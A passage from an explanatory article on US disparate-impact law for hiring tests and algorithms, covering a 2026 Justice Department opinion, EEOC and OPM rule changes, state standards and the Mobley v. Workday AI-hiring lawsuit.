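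Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2025) warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a search can also produce false alternatives. An expert who already knows how 1,000 people performed can try thousands of models until one matches the employer's accuracy with a smaller disparity. That model may fit those 1,000 people by luck and do worse on the next 1,000. Courts should therefore want it tested on people whose outcomes the expert didn't use to choose it. The paper concludes that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work, and that courts will have to judge what is reasonable.

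The search can also raise a legal problem. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs because of race or sex, so the developer can't add points for group B. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. A developer who compares models before anyone applies is therefore much safer legally than an employer who changes models after seeing who was selected.

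### The Justice Department's opinion

The EEOC asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is constitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Office's opinion of June 9, 2026, concludes that it isn't, because it pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and employers who fear a lawsuit can protect themselves by hiring to match racial proportions. The Office would therefore treat disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

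The Office sets three limits on liability:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school diplomas are presumptively job-related.
- Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Any alternative must work equally well, taking cost and other burdens into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

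Under these limits, the warehouse could defend its test without any data. The last limit would also make predictive multiplicity much less useful to applicants, because two models rarely perform identically, so an employer could nearly always find something to debate.

The Office of Legal Counsel also calls the validation rules in the Guidelines unlawful. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A small business could hardly document all this without hiring an expert. The Guidelines require validation only when a test has an adverse impact, but the Office points out that employers often can't know whether it does until they analyse their results by race.

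The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but it supports simpler validation rules more than it supports presuming that tests are valid. The reading of the case law is harder to accept. Duke Power lost its case over just such requirements, an aptitude test and a high school diploma. The Office suggests that the company probably did intend to discriminate, given its history of segregation. That may be true, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled against it. Congress then wrote the 1991 Act to move the law away from *Wards Cove*, which had required an employer's practice to serve its goals "in a significant way". The Office's standard is weaker than the one in *Wards Cove*. The Office replies that Congress overrode only the part of *Wards Cove* about who has to prove the defence, and that agencies should read an unclear statute in a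 way that avoids conflict with the Constitution.

Recent Supreme Court decisions give the Office some support. In 2015 the court said that disparate-impact claims in housing need limits to avoid encouraging racial quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it interpreted the Voting Rights Act's provision on discriminatory results to cover only cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Neither case was about hiring tests, and the Office's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

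Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks any screening device, including an AI system, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. She worries that AI systems will otherwise reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. In the Justice Department's announcement, the current chair, Andrea Lucas, welcomed the opinion for providing clarity. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said it would let businesses "hire based on performance".

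Blanche's phrase assumes what validation is supposed to test. An employer that hires by scores on an unvalidated test doesn't know how closely those scores match job performance. Anyone who wants the best workers hired should want to know this, whatever they think about disparate impact.

### Federal rules and state laws

In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule that removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. OPM says the rule still requires federal agencies' employment practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. Federal agencies therefore still have to do more when hiring than the Office of Legal Counsel thinks Title VII requires of a private company. OPM allowed 60 days for comments before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule.

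The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The law firm Seyfarth says the EEOC has explained very little of its reasoning. The rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

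On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on when employers may reject people because of arrests or convictions, effective immediately. It says employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted because of that guidance. The agency also wants to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workforces. Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal defended collecting the data, partly because employers need it to do validation studies and measure disparate impact.

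None of these changes repeals the 1991 Act, and applicants can still sue under it. Some states also have stricter standards. California's regulations require an employer to prove an "overriding legitimate business purpose" that makes the practice necessary to run the business safely and efficiently. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, require a practice to be necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. A national employer that stopped validating its hiring tests because of the Justice Department's opinion could still lose a lawsuit in these states.

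### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched case about AI in hiring has not yet reached the question of validity. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its AI tools and all rejected him (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workers, which could reproduce old biases. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

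Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in California, rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age-discrimination claim. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI and disparate impact that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

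The Justice Department's opinion covers only Title VII, so it doesn't address the age claim. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two appeals courts have held. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. Even if applicants can bring such claims, validation may matter less to their age claim than to their race claim. Under federal age law, an employer can defend a practice by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

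California's stricter test could matter most. In June 2026 Lin let claims under the state's employment law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, note that companies like Workday may therefore face claims under California law from applicants who live and apply for jobs elsewhere.

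The applicants asked in September 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, that employers decide whom to reject, and that each employer chooses which features to switch on. Workday also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

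These arguments concern the first step, whether a particular practice caused a disparity. Workday's point about the 500 employers is fair, since most applicants for any job get rejected, with or without AI. But the applicants can't easily compare rejection rates. According to Bot Mutiny, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over don't include it. In June Lin also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data (*Law360's Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Workday may already know whether its tools have a disparate impact, or whether a less discriminatory version would work as well, but the applicants will have to find out without those data.

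If the case does reach the second step, Workday's claims about what its features do will matter. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's résumé with the job posting, which the employer writes. It could do this perfectly and still fail to identify good workers if the posting lists skills that the job doesn't need. Someone would have to validate the posting as well as the software.

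### What validity proves

The two sides in the 2026 dispute disagree about how much evidence an employer needs because they disagree about what validity proves. The Office of Legal Counsel treats validity as evidence about motive. In its view, an employer with a plausible business reason for a test is less likely to be using it as a cover for discrimination, even if the test predicts poorly, because people can sincerely believe in a bad test. That view leaves little reason to measure how well the test predicts.

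On the older view, which fits *Griggs* and the 1991 Act better, validity proves that the employer gets a benefit from the test that can justify its effect on the excluded group. The size of the benefit then matters, as the court recognised in *Lanning*, and so does whether the employer could get the same benefit with less harm. A correlation of 0.3 is evidence of a benefit, but it can't justify the warehouse's disparity if a second model has the same correlation and a smaller disparity.

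Validity does not prove, on either view, that the rejected applicants would have done the job badly, and federal law doesn't give people a general right to an accurate test. If the warehouse switched to a test that had no predictive value but rejected both groups at the same rate, it would hire ten fewer good workers in every hundred, and Title VII would not require it to validate the new test.
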